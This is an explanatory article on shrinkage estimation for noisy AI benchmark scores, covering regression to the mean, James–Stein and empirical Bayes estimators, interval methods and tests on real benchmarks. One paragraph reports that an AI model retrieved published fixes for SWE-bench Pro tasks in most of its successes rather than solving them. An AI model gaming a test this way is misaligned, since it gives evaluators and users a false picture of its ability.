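# Shrinkage estimation for noisy AI benchmark scores and capability trends

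## Why do extreme benchmark scores tend to fall on a retest?

Researchers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking each answer. The usual score is the percentage of items a system gets right. Buyers and developers use these scores to rank models, and forecasters plot successive releases' scores over time to estimate how fast AI is improving. But many benchmarks are small, sometimes only a few dozen items, and a score on a small test depends partly on luck.

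Shrinkage estimation is a family of statistical methods that adjust noisy results for luck. They move each result part of the way towards something steadier, such as the average of similar results or a longer-run trend. The noisier the result, the further they move it. Specialists in educational testing had a version by the 1940s. The methods are based on regression to the mean, which is the tendency of results chosen for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again.

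### Observed scores and true scores

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams in the early twentieth century, treats a score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a model would get over unlimited items of the same kind. The error averages zero over many repetitions of the test. Error that comes from testing on a finite set of items is called sampling error. Most AI evaluations assume this model of scores without stating it, according to *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the assumption explicit by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) similarly separates "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed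 set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar ones. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

Suppose eight models each answer 50 items and score 76, 68, 64, 60, 58, 54, 52 and 48%. The mean is 60%, and the variance of the scores is about 83 squared percentage points. For a model with a true score p on n items, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n. At 60% on 50 items, that is 0.6 × 0.4 / 50 = 0.0048, or 48 squared points, so a typical error is about 7 points in either direction. If the models' errors are independent, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Luck could therefore account for 48 of the 83 squared points, more than half the variance, and real differences for the other 35.

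That split is rough because it is based on only eight scores. If all eight models had a true score of 60%, luck alone would produce a spread this wide about one time in ten.

### What a fresh test should show

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences. Here it is 35/83, or about 0.42. Truman Kelley's formula from 1947, which Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, apply to percentage scores, uses it to estimate a true score:

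estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

For the top model this gives 0.42 × 76 + 0.58 × 60, or about 67%, which is also the best guess for its score on 50 new items. That guess will typically be off by about 8 points because chance affects the new score too. Even so, the model has about a seven in eight chance of scoring below 76, even if the model itself hasn't changed. By the same formula, the bottom model's score should rise from 48% to about 55%.

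High scores tend to fall on a retest because the models that earn them have mostly had good luck, even though good and bad luck balance out among models with the same true score. A score of 76 could come from a true score of 67 and nine points of good luck, or from a true score of 85 and nine points of bad luck. In a group that averages 60, with true scores that typically sit 6 points from the mean, the first explanation is much more likely because a true 67 is common and a true 85 is extremely rare. The spread of scores across the group does not shrink on the retest, since other models will have good luck that time.

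Kelley's formula assumes we have no prior reason to expect the top model to differ from the other seven. If it were a new-generation system and the others were a year old, 60 would be the wrong figure to pull its score towards. The formula also needs a decent estimate of the noise, and the 48 above is only a textbook value.

### Where the noise comes from

When a model answers each item once, p(1 − p)/n already covers luck from both the choice of items and run-to-run randomness. Another 50 items might have suited the model better, and a language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Miller writes the variance of a score as the sum of the variances from these two sources, divided by the number of items. In his worked case, where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, item choice accounts for a third of the variance and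 run-to-run randomness for two thirds. Averaging two answers per item then removes a third of the total variance, averaging four removes half, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for which a model must write fixes that pass automated tests. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Variation remained even at a temperature of zero (temperature governs how randomly a model picks its words). Reported improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run can therefore be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises the same team's power analysis, which found that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about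 nine runs and a gain of 1 point about 36.

One of those configurations averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. In sampling theory, the total standard error for 500 items at that score is a little over 2 points, so run-to-run randomness accounted for about a quarter of the error variance and the choice of items for the rest. Another configuration averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and run-to-run randomness accounted for about half of its error variance.

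A stable total can hide many changes in individual verdicts. In a small retest in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 went from 9 out of 18 to 8 out of 18 on the same items. Only 11 verdicts were the same both times, but the total barely moved because the changes in each direction nearly offset each other.

Item choice can make scores vary more than the simple formula predicts, because benchmark items often come in families. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew 40 random tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified and found that a typical system's score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, close to the formula's prediction. Qiu also tested GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems in which each template yields many variants with different numbers. The standard deviation was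 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve another from the same template, so the ten-template test provides much less information than 100 independent items would.

The third source of noise is the grader, which on many benchmarks is another language model. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in results on part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and that disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for a further 16.7%. Neither adding items nor asking the same judge again corrects for a judge that is too lenient across the board. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, AI judges were highly consistent with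 themselves, but the best of them beat a second trained human rater at matching the human marks on only one of four essay sets.

A score regresses on a retest only to the extent that the retest redraws the chance errors in it. Rerunning the top model on the same 50 items redraws only the run-to-run error. If that error made up a quarter of the sampling variance in the eight-model example, the expected fall would be about 2 points, compared with about 9 on fresh items. A biased grader's error remains unless the grader changes. A result that replicates on the same items with the same grader can therefore still be several points from the true score.

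### Errors that models share

The example so far has treated the eight models' errors as independent, which would be right if each had its own set of 50 items. Normally they all sit the same test. If the 50 items happen to be easy, everyone's score goes up, and that part of the error cancels when anyone compares two models. For scores A and B on the same items,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

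and the covariance is positive whenever the models tend to find the same items hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked this across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. His rule of thumb is that the variance of a difference on shared items is about equal to the variance of one model's score. With independent errors it would be twice that. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% need to be 11 points apart for statistical significance if the analyst ignores the pairing, and 8 points apart if the analyst uses it. With averaging over repeated answers as well, 2 to 4 points is enough.

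By Wang's rule, about half of the 48 squared points of noise is common to all eight models and cannot affect their order. That leaves about 24 of the 83 squared points as noise that separates one model from another. Reliability rises to about 0.71, and the top model's expected lead over the group average on a fresh shared test is 11 points, compared with 7 when errors are treated as independent. Assuming independent errors therefore overstates the noise in a ranking. The shared half still makes the group's average uncertain by about 5 points, which matters when judging whether the models pass a fixed bar but not when choosing the best one.

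In paired comparisons, the difficulty of shared questions cancels, and Wang found that run-to-run randomness then usually exceeds the leftover item noise. Repeated runs therefore improve rankings more than they improve absolute scores. Comparing more than two models adds another problem, because more pairs give more chances for a fluke. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared exam questions and concluded that ranking claims hold only if the analysis allows for both the pairing and the number of comparisons. Singling out the winner introduces a separate bias, which is better discussed with leaderboards.

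### Other reasons a retest score can fall

Regression to the mean is a tempting explanation for any disappointing second result, and often it is the wrong one.

The simplest explanation other than luck is that the model had access to the answers. Sometimes the test items were in its training data, which researchers call contamination, and sometimes it finds the answers during the test. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It found that in 63% of its successes, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed off the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the finding did not favor Cursor. Luck is not a plausible explanation for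 drops this large, because the sampling error of a score near 87% on the benchmark's 731 public tasks is a little over one point.

The effect of tuning to a public test is harder to separate from luck. A developer who tries many versions of a model or prompt and keeps whichever scores best on a public benchmark will keep some that were just lucky, and their scores will tend to fall on a retest. The developer will also keep versions that exploit real quirks of the benchmark's items. That advantage remains however many times the public items are rerun, but disappears on new items.

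Scores can also shift because the test itself changes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject correct work, and others have tests so loose that incomplete work passes, so repairs could move a score either way. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that several previously unsolved tasks became solvable after version 2.1 of its command-line benchmark altered 28 tasks. Snorkel AI compared 14 pairings of model and software, and most scored higher on the new version, one of them by 12.1 points. The later Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed tasks that had become too easy, which by itself lowers every model's percentage. Scores also depend on hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the least and most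 generous computing set-ups.

| Cause | High scorers | Low scorers | Average of all models | Would a longer first test have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | Fall | Rise | About the same | Yes |
| Leaked answers | Fall if they had the answers | Fall if they had the answers | Falls | No |
| Tuning to a public test | Fall if tuned | Fall if tuned | Falls | Partly |
| Harder new items | Fall | Fall | Falls | No |

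Retesting the low scorers is a useful check, but people rarely do it. If only the top model takes the new test, a 9-point fall is consistent with every case in the table. Running the whole group on old and new items under the same conditions distinguishes most of these cases.

Rewording the questions is a borderline case of regression to the mean. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a set of school arithmetic problems in their original wording, but it answered every tested rewording correctly for only 38.2% of them. Strong models mostly lost correct answers after rewording, while weak models often gained them. This looks a lot like regression to the mean, and some of it probably is, since the original wording was one draw from many possible ones. But some of it occurs because a model that scores 93% has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct.

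### Error bars on small benchmarks

The standard way to show sampling error is a 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of the sampling variance. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller recommends the method for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that many current benchmarks are far too small for it. Their examples include a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark with 75 tasks.

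They tested the intervals by simulation, where the true score is known. They drew 100 true scores evenly between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 test results for each one at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. The standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time on 100-item tests and less often on smaller ones. The formula also fails when a model gets every item right or every item wrong. A perfect result gives an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval is a single point at 100%, even if the test had only 20 items. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed answers thousands of times, were also poor on small tests.

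The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both worked as replacements in the simple case. The Wilson interval, a standard adjustment for percentages, stays between 0 and 100 and does not shrink to zero width at either end. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values assumed before the data are in. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every true score as equally likely. After S correct answers out of N, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and the interval is its middle 95%. Both intervals take one or two lines of code. For items in families, only a Bayesian model that represented the families gave the right coverage at every size.

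Bowyer and colleagues call the standard 95% interval's shortfall in coverage "fairly catastrophic", which seems strong for a 100-item test, where about one interval in 13 misses the true score instead of the intended one in 20. Coverage falls much further when the intervals ignore families of related items. In Qiu's test with ten templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Using a separate pilot set to estimate how alike the variants were, and widening the intervals accordingly, brought coverage on such concentrated tests back to between 93% and 98%.

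For the top model in the running example, with 38 right out of 50, the standard interval runs from 64 to 88% and the Wilson interval from 63 to 86%. 67% is near the bottom of both, and neither uses the other seven scores. The flat-prior Bayesian estimate shrinks slightly, from 76 to 75%, but towards 50%, the centre of the flat prior. Shrinking it to 67% requires a prior that reflects how the rest of the group performed.

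## How is a shrunken score calculated?

A prior that reflects the rest of the group needs a centre and a spread. The usual choice is a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean M is the typical true score and whose variance A measures how much true scores differ from model to model. The test then adds normal noise with variance V. Statisticians call this the normal-normal model, and it leads to a weighted average:

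estimate = (1 − B) × observed score + B × target

For now, the target is M. The shrinkage factor, B, is the share of the distance between the score and the target that the adjustment removes. The score is unchanged when B = 0 and equals the target when B = 1.

### How far to shrink

The error of this estimate has two parts. One is the luck that remains from the observed score, which is (1 − B) times the noise. The other arises because the target is not this particular model's true score, and it is B times the gap between them. The noise has variance V, the gap has variance A, and the two are independent, so

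expected squared error = (1 − B)² × V + B² × A

Raising B removes luck but adds error from the target. The sum is smallest where (1 − B) × V = B × A, which gives

B = V / (V + A) = noise variance / (noise variance + true variance)

At that value, the expected squared error is V × (1 − B), which is less than the raw score's error of V.

This derivation uses only variances, so it gives the best weighted average whatever the shape of the two distributions. When both are normal, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate, and no other formula does better on average.

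Kelley's reliability is 1 − B, so his 1947 formula for exam scores is the same calculation. Other fields arrived at it separately. *Empirical Bayes for multiple sample sizes* (Said, 2017) lists image processing, insurance and animal breeding, each of which has its own name for it. Actuaries have used a version since 1918, according to *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (Morris, 1983).

### Estimating the prior from the scores

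In practice nobody knows M and A beforehand. Empirical Bayes methods estimate them from the same group of results. For the eight models, the group mean of 60% serves as M, and A is the observed variance minus the noise variance:

A = 83.4 − 48 = 35.4

B = 48 / (48 + 35.4) = 0.575

The top model's estimate is then 66.8%, as with Kelley's formula.

This "plug-in" factor comes from putting an estimate of A into a formula meant for a known A. On average it shrinks scores too far, because B depends on the reciprocal of the observed variance. If the observed variance were 50% too low in one group and 50% too high in another, the reciprocals would be 2 and 0.67 times the right value, averaging 1.33 instead of 1. Morris corrects for this when k units are shrunk toward their own mean by multiplying the plug-in factor by (k − 3)/(k − 1). For eight models the multiplier is 5/7, which lowers B to 0.411,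 the James–Stein factor, and makes the top model's estimate 69.4%.

| Observed score (%) | Plug-in estimate (B = 0.575) | James–Stein estimate (B = 0.411) |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| 68 | 63.4 | 64.7 |
| 64 | 61.7 | 62.4 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 58 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| 54 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 52 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
| 48 | 54.9 | 52.9 |

The order of the models is the same in every column, because one B applies to all of them.

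A longer test would affect the estimate much more than the choice between these two factors. If a model scored 76% on 500 items, in a group with the same mean and true variance, V would be 4.8 instead of 48, B would fall to 0.12, and the estimate would be 74.1%.

Eight scores are also too few to estimate B precisely. The usual chi-square calculation gives a 95% interval for B from about 0.14 to its maximum of 1. Across that interval, the top model's estimate falls from 74% to 60%, so the difference between 66.8% and 69.4% is small compared with the uncertainty.

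The right V depends on the question being asked. For ranking models on a shared test, Wang's rule of thumb leaves a V of only 24 squared points. This halves the James–Stein factor to 0.21 and puts the top model about 13 points above the group mean.

### The James–Stein theorem

So far the case for shrinkage has rested on a prior, but it doesn't need one. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (1956), Charles Stein proved that when there are three or more means to estimate, some estimator has lower total squared error on average than the raw results, whatever the true means are. James and Stein gave a simple formula for one in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961).

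The theorem concerns k independent results, each normal with its own unknown mean, and all with the same known noise variance V. The analyst picks a fixed target for each result without looking at the data. Let Q be the sum of the squared distances between the results and their targets. If k is at least three, then shrinking every result by

B = (k − 2) × V / Q

gives a smaller expected total squared error than leaving the results alone, whatever the true means are. No prior appears anywhere in the statement, and the quantities need not even be related to each other.

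Intuitively, shrinkage helps because noise makes a set of results too spread out. On average, each squared distance from the target is the true squared distance plus V. Over k results, Q is therefore too large by about k × V, wherever the true means lie. Moving the results toward the target corrects for some of this. Stein originally made this kind of argument for large k.

The exact argument also shows why the number has to be three. Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician, gives a short proof in a textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. Measure everything in units that make V equal to 1, and shrink each result by a factor of c/Q, for some constant c. Integration by parts then gives

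expected total squared error = k − E[(2c(k − 2) − c²) / Q]

where E means the average over repetitions of the experiment. The k at the front is the error of the raw results. The c² term is the cost of moving the results at all. The 2c(k − 2) term is the saving, which comes from the tendency of shrinkage to move results against their own noise. The saving has k − 2 in it instead of k because a result with a large error also makes Q larger, which weakens the shrinkage just when it would help most. With three or more means, any c between 0 and 2(k − 2) reduces the total error, and c = k − 2 reduces it most. With one or two means the saving is zero or negative, and Stein proved that no other estimator beats the raw results everywhere in those cases.

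When the target is the group's own mean, as in the eight-model example, estimating it uses one more degree of freedom. The factor becomes (k − 3) × V / Q, and the theorem applies only to four or more means. In the example, Q is 584, so B is 5 × 48 / 584, or 0.411, as before.

The gain is largest when the fixed targets are exactly right, in which case the total error falls from k × V to 2 × V, however many means there are. As the true means move away from their targets, Q grows, B approaches zero and the gain disappears. If true scores vary as much as the eight models' seem to, the James–Stein estimate would typically be off by 5.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the raw score and 4.5 for an estimate made with M and A known. Estimating the prior from eight scores therefore loses more than a third of the possible reduction in squared error.

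Some of the theorem's conditions are easy to relax. James and Stein also gave a version for unknown noise variance, and showed that normal noise isn't essential. The measure of error matters more, because the guarantee covers the equally weighted sum of squared errors over all the units, not the error on any one of them. Morris points out that the guarantee can fail if errors on one unit count even twice as much as the average for the others.

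The formula also has a flaw that is simple to fix. If the observed scores happen to lie close together, Q can be smaller than (k − 3) × V, and B then exceeds 1. An above-average model would end up below average. The positive-part correction caps the factor:

B = min(1, (k − 3) × V / Q)

For the eight models, the cap would apply if Q fell below 240, and every model would then get the same estimate, 60%. The capped version has a smaller expected total error than the original for every set of true means. Morris prefers to cap the plug-in factor at 1 before multiplying it by 5/7, so that his estimates for eight models always keep some of their spread.

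### Eighteen baseball players

In the best-known test of the method, Efron and Morris (*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, 1975) used the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of official at-bats that end in a hit, so each at-bat is much like a pass-or-fail test item. Most of the players batted several hundred more times, so their later averages were a fairly good measure of their true ability.

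Efron and Morris first transformed the averages so that each had a noise variance of about 1. The James–Stein factor was 0.791, so the estimates kept about a fifth of each player's distance from the group mean. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. On the ordinary scale, the typical error fell from about .065 to about .034. The shrunken estimate was more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

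This is an impressive result for such a simple formula, but the example suits it. All the players had the same number of at-bats, their abilities were fairly similar, and 45 at-bats is a very noisy sample. However, the rest-of-season averages also contain some luck, which adds to the error of both methods and makes the better one's relative advantage look smaller.

Efron and Morris deliberately included a player likely to cause trouble for shrinkage, Roberto Clemente, whose long record showed he was an exceptional hitter. He started the season at .400 and finished at .346. The raw average therefore missed by .054, and the shrunken estimate of .290 missed by .056. Efron's later chapter skips the transformation and gets .294, which misses by .052. On these figures, the shrunken estimate was about as far off as the raw average, but too low rather than too high, so the standard account that shrinkage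 served Clemente badly needs some qualification.

The better objection is that the estimate ignored what everyone knew about Clemente. Shrinking all the players toward one mean makes sense if they are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguishes their likely values, but Clemente's earlier seasons did distinguish him. Morris makes the same point by noting that adding a pitcher's batting average, or the success rate of a new product, to the 18 players' averages would probably make the estimates worse for everyone. The theorem still holds for such a mixture, but it guarantees only that the total error will be lower, on average, than that of the raw results, not that it will be lower than with shrinkage within a sensible group.

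A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the damage to an outlier more clearly than Clemente's season does. It uses ten true means, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4.00, with a noise variance of 1, and shrinks the estimates toward zero. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinkage reduced the average squared error for each of the nine and cut the total for all ten from 10.12 to 8.13, but it raised the outlier's error from 1.08 to 2.04. The harm can be much worse in large groups. Stein calculated that in a group of k units, a single unit's expected squared error could reach about k/4 times the noise variance, so one unit among 100 could have about 25 times the expected squared error of its raw result.

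One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move any result. Efron and Morris call this a limited translation estimator. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's estimate is .334, much closer to his eventual .346. A limit of about this size should lose around 10% of the reduction in total error on average, although in the 1970 data the total error was slightly lower than under full shrinkage, at about 4.5. But the limit applies whether a player's extreme average comes from talent or luck. Thurman Munson started at .178 and finished at .316, and his error was the largest in the group under every method. Full shrinkage halved his error on the transformed scale, from 2.17 to 1.08, and the limit raised it to 1.25.

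### Pass-or-fail items

The normal model is only an approximation for benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. The beta-binomial model fits them directly. It uses a beta distribution as the prior for the true score, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, as in a series of weighted coin tosses. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and a model gets s of n items right, the updated distribution is Beta(a + s, b + n − s), with mean

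estimate = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like a + b extra items, a of which the model answered correctly. The shrinkage factor is (a + b) / (a + b + n). Bowyer and colleagues' intervals use a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which is equivalent to adding two items with one answered correctly, so it hardly moved the top model's score.

Empirical Bayes chooses a and b to match the group. For the eight models, matching the mean and the noise-adjusted variance gives roughly Beta(39, 26), which is equivalent to adding 65 items with 39 right. The top model then has 38 + 39 = 77 right out of 50 + 65 = 115, an estimate of 67.0%. This is almost the same as the plug-in estimate from the normal model, and the method also tends to shrink too far in small groups. A prior equivalent to the James–Stein factor would add about 35 items instead of 65.

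The normal and beta-binomial models differ more near 0 and 100%. Suppose another AI model gets 20 out of 20. If an analyst estimates its noise from its own score, V = 0 and B = 0, so the normal model leaves the score at 100%. The beta-binomial estimate is 59/85, or 69%. That may be too low for an AI model that is far better than the rest, but it reflects how weak the evidence from 20 items is.

Morris also gives a reason to use the beta distribution for binomial data when the true shape of the prior is unknown. The beta is the cautious choice among priors with the same mean and variance, because if the true prior is a different one of these, the estimates' expected squared error is no larger than the error calculated from the beta.

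### Unequal tests and better targets

Benchmarks often have categories of different sizes, and models don't always sit the same number of items. Each result then has its own noise variance V_i and its own factor:

B_i = V_i / (V_i + A)

Shrinkage can change the order of the results. Suppose a model in the same group as before scores 80% on 20 items. Its noise variance is about 120 squared points, its B is 0.77, and its estimate is 64.6%, well below the 74.1% for a model that scored 76% on 500 items. Said gives the example of a film website whose top-rated film has only two ratings. The same adjustment would stop that film from leading the list.

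Morris found that when some results are noisier than others, estimators that keep the James–Stein theorem's guarantee for equally weighted errors have to shrink the precise results more than the noisy ones, a pattern he calls "absurd". For practical work he recommends the empirical Bayes version and accepts that it relies on the assumed prior.

The group mean is also a poor target for a model known to be newer or much larger than the rest. The Fay–Herriot estimator replaces the mean with a regression prediction:

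estimate = (1 − B_i) × observed score + B_i × predicted score

A is now the variance of true scores around their predictions, so it gets smaller as the regression improves. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot developed the method for the US Census Bureau in the 1970s. According to Morris, the government needed income estimates for about 15,000 places with fewer than 500 people, and the samples from the 1970 census were too small to provide them. Fay and Herriot predicted each place's income from housing values and tax records, then combined the prediction with the local sample, giving the prediction most of the weight where the sample was small.

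In the eight-model example, suppose a regression on model size predicts 71% for the top model, and that true scores typically fall within about 4 points of such predictions, so A is 16. B rises to 48/64 = 0.75, and the estimate is 0.25 × 76 + 0.75 × 71, or about 72%. The score is shrunk more heavily than before, but the estimate is higher than both earlier ones because the target is closer to the observed score. This calculation treats the regression as known. Estimating its two coefficients from the eight models would use another degree of freedom and lower the multiplier on the plug-in factor from 5/7 to 4/6.

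When the noise variances differ, the regression and A depend on each other. Morris's procedure starts with a guess at A, gives each result a weight of 1/(V_i + A), fits the regression and computes a new A from the residuals. It repeats these steps until A stabilizes, usually after four to eight rounds. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, apply the same kind of formula to benchmark topics with few questions. Their regression uses the topic's text, the language model's confidence and the model's identity. To estimate A, they average the squared gaps between observed and predicted scores and subtract the noise variance, replacing any negative result with zero. They fit the regression on one half of the data and estimate A on the other, because a regression appears more accurate than it is on the data used to fit it.

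The regression can also be a trend over time. Morris used one to ask whether Ty Cobb, who had the highest career batting average in baseball, was ever truly a .400 hitter. Cobb batted over .400 in three of his 24 seasons. Morris fitted a curve to his career and shrank each season's average toward it, typically by 62% of the distance. The estimate for his best season, 1911, was .392, down from his actual average of .420, and no season's estimate reached .400. Yet, treating the seasons as independent, Morris calculated a chance of about 88% that Cobb was a true .400 hitter in at least one of them.

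These findings are compatible because shrunken estimates vary less than the true values do. In the eight-model example, the plug-in estimates have a variance of about 15 squared points, while the estimated variance of the true scores is 35. Each estimate is a sensible best guess for its own model, but counting the estimates above a high threshold is a poor way to work out how many models have true scores above it.

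### Tweedie's formula

All of these methods assume a shape for the prior. Tweedie's formula, which is popular in genetics, avoids this by using the distribution of the observed results:

estimate = observed score + V × slope of log p at the observed score

Here p is the density of observed results across the whole group, so it is high where results are common. Where p falls as scores rise, its slope is negative and the estimate moves down, for the same reason that a high score tends to fall on a retest.

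The proof starts from the density p at an observed score, which is the average, over all possible true scores, of the chance of observing that score. With normal noise, the slope of that chance equals the chance multiplied by (true score − observed score) / V. Averaging these slopes over true scores gives the slope of p. Dividing by p then gives the expected gap between the true and observed scores, divided by V, and rearranging gives the formula. If p is normal, the result is the familiar shrinkage toward the mean. For the top model, the adjustment is −48 × 16 / 83.4, or −9.2 points, which gives 66.8% again.

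When results form clusters, the formula can pull a score toward a nearby cluster, whereas the normal model pulls it toward the average of all models. If a leaderboard had a large group of models near 50% and a smaller one near 80%, the formula would move a model at 83% toward 80%. This form of shrinkage does less harm to a small group of unusually strong models.

However, the analyst has to estimate the slope of a density, which takes a lot of results, particularly at the extremes, where the correction matters most. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse in genetic association studies* describes how geneticists estimate it, starting by dividing the range of results into bins of equal width. *SumVg* uses the formula to correct the apparent effects of genetic variants, the most extreme of which tend to be partly due to luck. Genetic studies have enough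 variants to show the shape of the distribution, but eight benchmark scores are too few.

### Intervals around a shrunken score

A shrunken estimate also needs an error bar. If M and A were known, the remaining variance would be V × (1 − B). With the James–Stein factor, the standard 95% interval for the top model would then be 69.4 ± 10.4, or 59% to 80%.

That interval is too narrow, because it treats the estimated prior as if it were exact. The group mean of 60% is itself a noisy estimate, and so is B. Morris therefore proposes a larger variance:

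variance = V × (1 − B × (k − 1)/k) + (2/(k − 3)) × B² × (observed score − group mean)²

The (k − 1)/k in the first term allows for error in the group mean. The second term allows for error in B, and it grows with distance from the mean. Changing B has no effect on the estimate for a model at exactly 60%, the group mean, but even a small change noticeably shifts the estimate for a model at 76%.

For the top model the two terms are 30.7 and 17.3, which add up to 48.0. The interval is 69.4 ± 13.6, or 56 to 83%. An interval around the raw score, with the same V of 48, would be equally wide, so shrinkage has moved the interval here without narrowing it. The interval for the model at 60% is narrower, at 49 to 71%. Reporting 59 to 80% for the top model would overstate how precise an estimate based on eight scores can be.

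The benefit is larger with more units. In the baseball data, Morris's 95% intervals were 37% shorter than the standard ones and contained all 18 rest-of-season averages, while the standard intervals contained 17. However, all the intervals in a group use the same estimated mean and spread, so if the estimate of A is much too low, they are likely to miss the true values together.

Morris's adjustment doesn't correct for error from assuming the wrong shape for the prior. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that a nominal 95% interval from the normal model can contain the true value as little as 74% of the time. Coverage is lowest when shrinkage is heavy and the prior has most true values at the centre and the rest far out. Point estimates are much less sensitive to the assumption of a normal prior, so a shrunken score can be reasonable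 even when its interval is badly wrong.

Their solution keeps the same estimate but uses a multiplier larger than 1.96. The multiplier depends on how strong the shrinkage is and how heavy the tails of the true values seem to be. If the true values are normally distributed, the interval is only slightly longer than the usual one. In an application to the effects of US neighbourhoods on children's later incomes, the robust intervals averaged between 12% and 25% of the length of the unshrunk ones, depending on the specification.

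This guarantee has limits for benchmark work. The method estimates the variance and the tails from the group, which is hard with eight models. When the true values are fixed, the 95% coverage holds only on average across the group, so the intervals could contain the true score for nearly every ordinary model and still miss it for the one exceptional model, which is often the one of most interest.

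## Does shrinkage improve scores on small sets of questions?

In most tests on real benchmarks, shrinkage has made scores from small sets of questions more accurate. It works well when a benchmark has many small topics, or when the tested model resembles models researchers have already measured. When the tested model is stronger than all the earlier ones, methods that use data from those models have often been less accurate than the raw score.

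### Topic scores within a benchmark

A benchmark with thousands of questions may have only a dozen on a particular topic, so a model's raw score on that topic is very noisy. Fogliato and colleagues, whose regression-based estimator appeared in the previous section, ran the first broad test of whether shrinkage helps. The test covered four small open models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2b, Phi-3-Mini and OpenLLaMA-3B) and twelve multiple-choice datasets. They divided each dataset into at least 40 subgroups by topic or task, and clustered similar questions when a dataset had no topics.

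They drew a small sample from each dataset, with only about ten questions in some subgroups, and estimated each model's accuracy on each subgroup in three ways. The direct estimate is the raw score, the regression estimate is the regression's prediction alone, and the empirical Bayes estimate combines the two. They repeated this 1,000 times and treated accuracy on the full dataset as the truth.

On average, the squared error of the empirical Bayes estimates was about 30% lower than that of the direct estimates and about 20% lower than that of the regression. To get the same 30% reduction from raw scores alone, an evaluator would need about 40% more questions in every subgroup. In subgroups of 15 questions or fewer, the empirical Bayes estimates mostly followed the regression, and in larger ones they stayed close to the raw scores.

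In another experiment, every subgroup had the same number of questions. The median squared error of empirical Bayes across datasets was 0.81 times that of the direct estimate with 10 questions per subgroup, 0.84 times with 20, and 0.86 times with 50. For the regression alone, the ratios were 0.90, 1.03 and 1.52. More questions make the direct estimate less noisy but do little to correct a regression that predicts the wrong level, so the regression was clearly the worst of the three by 50 questions.

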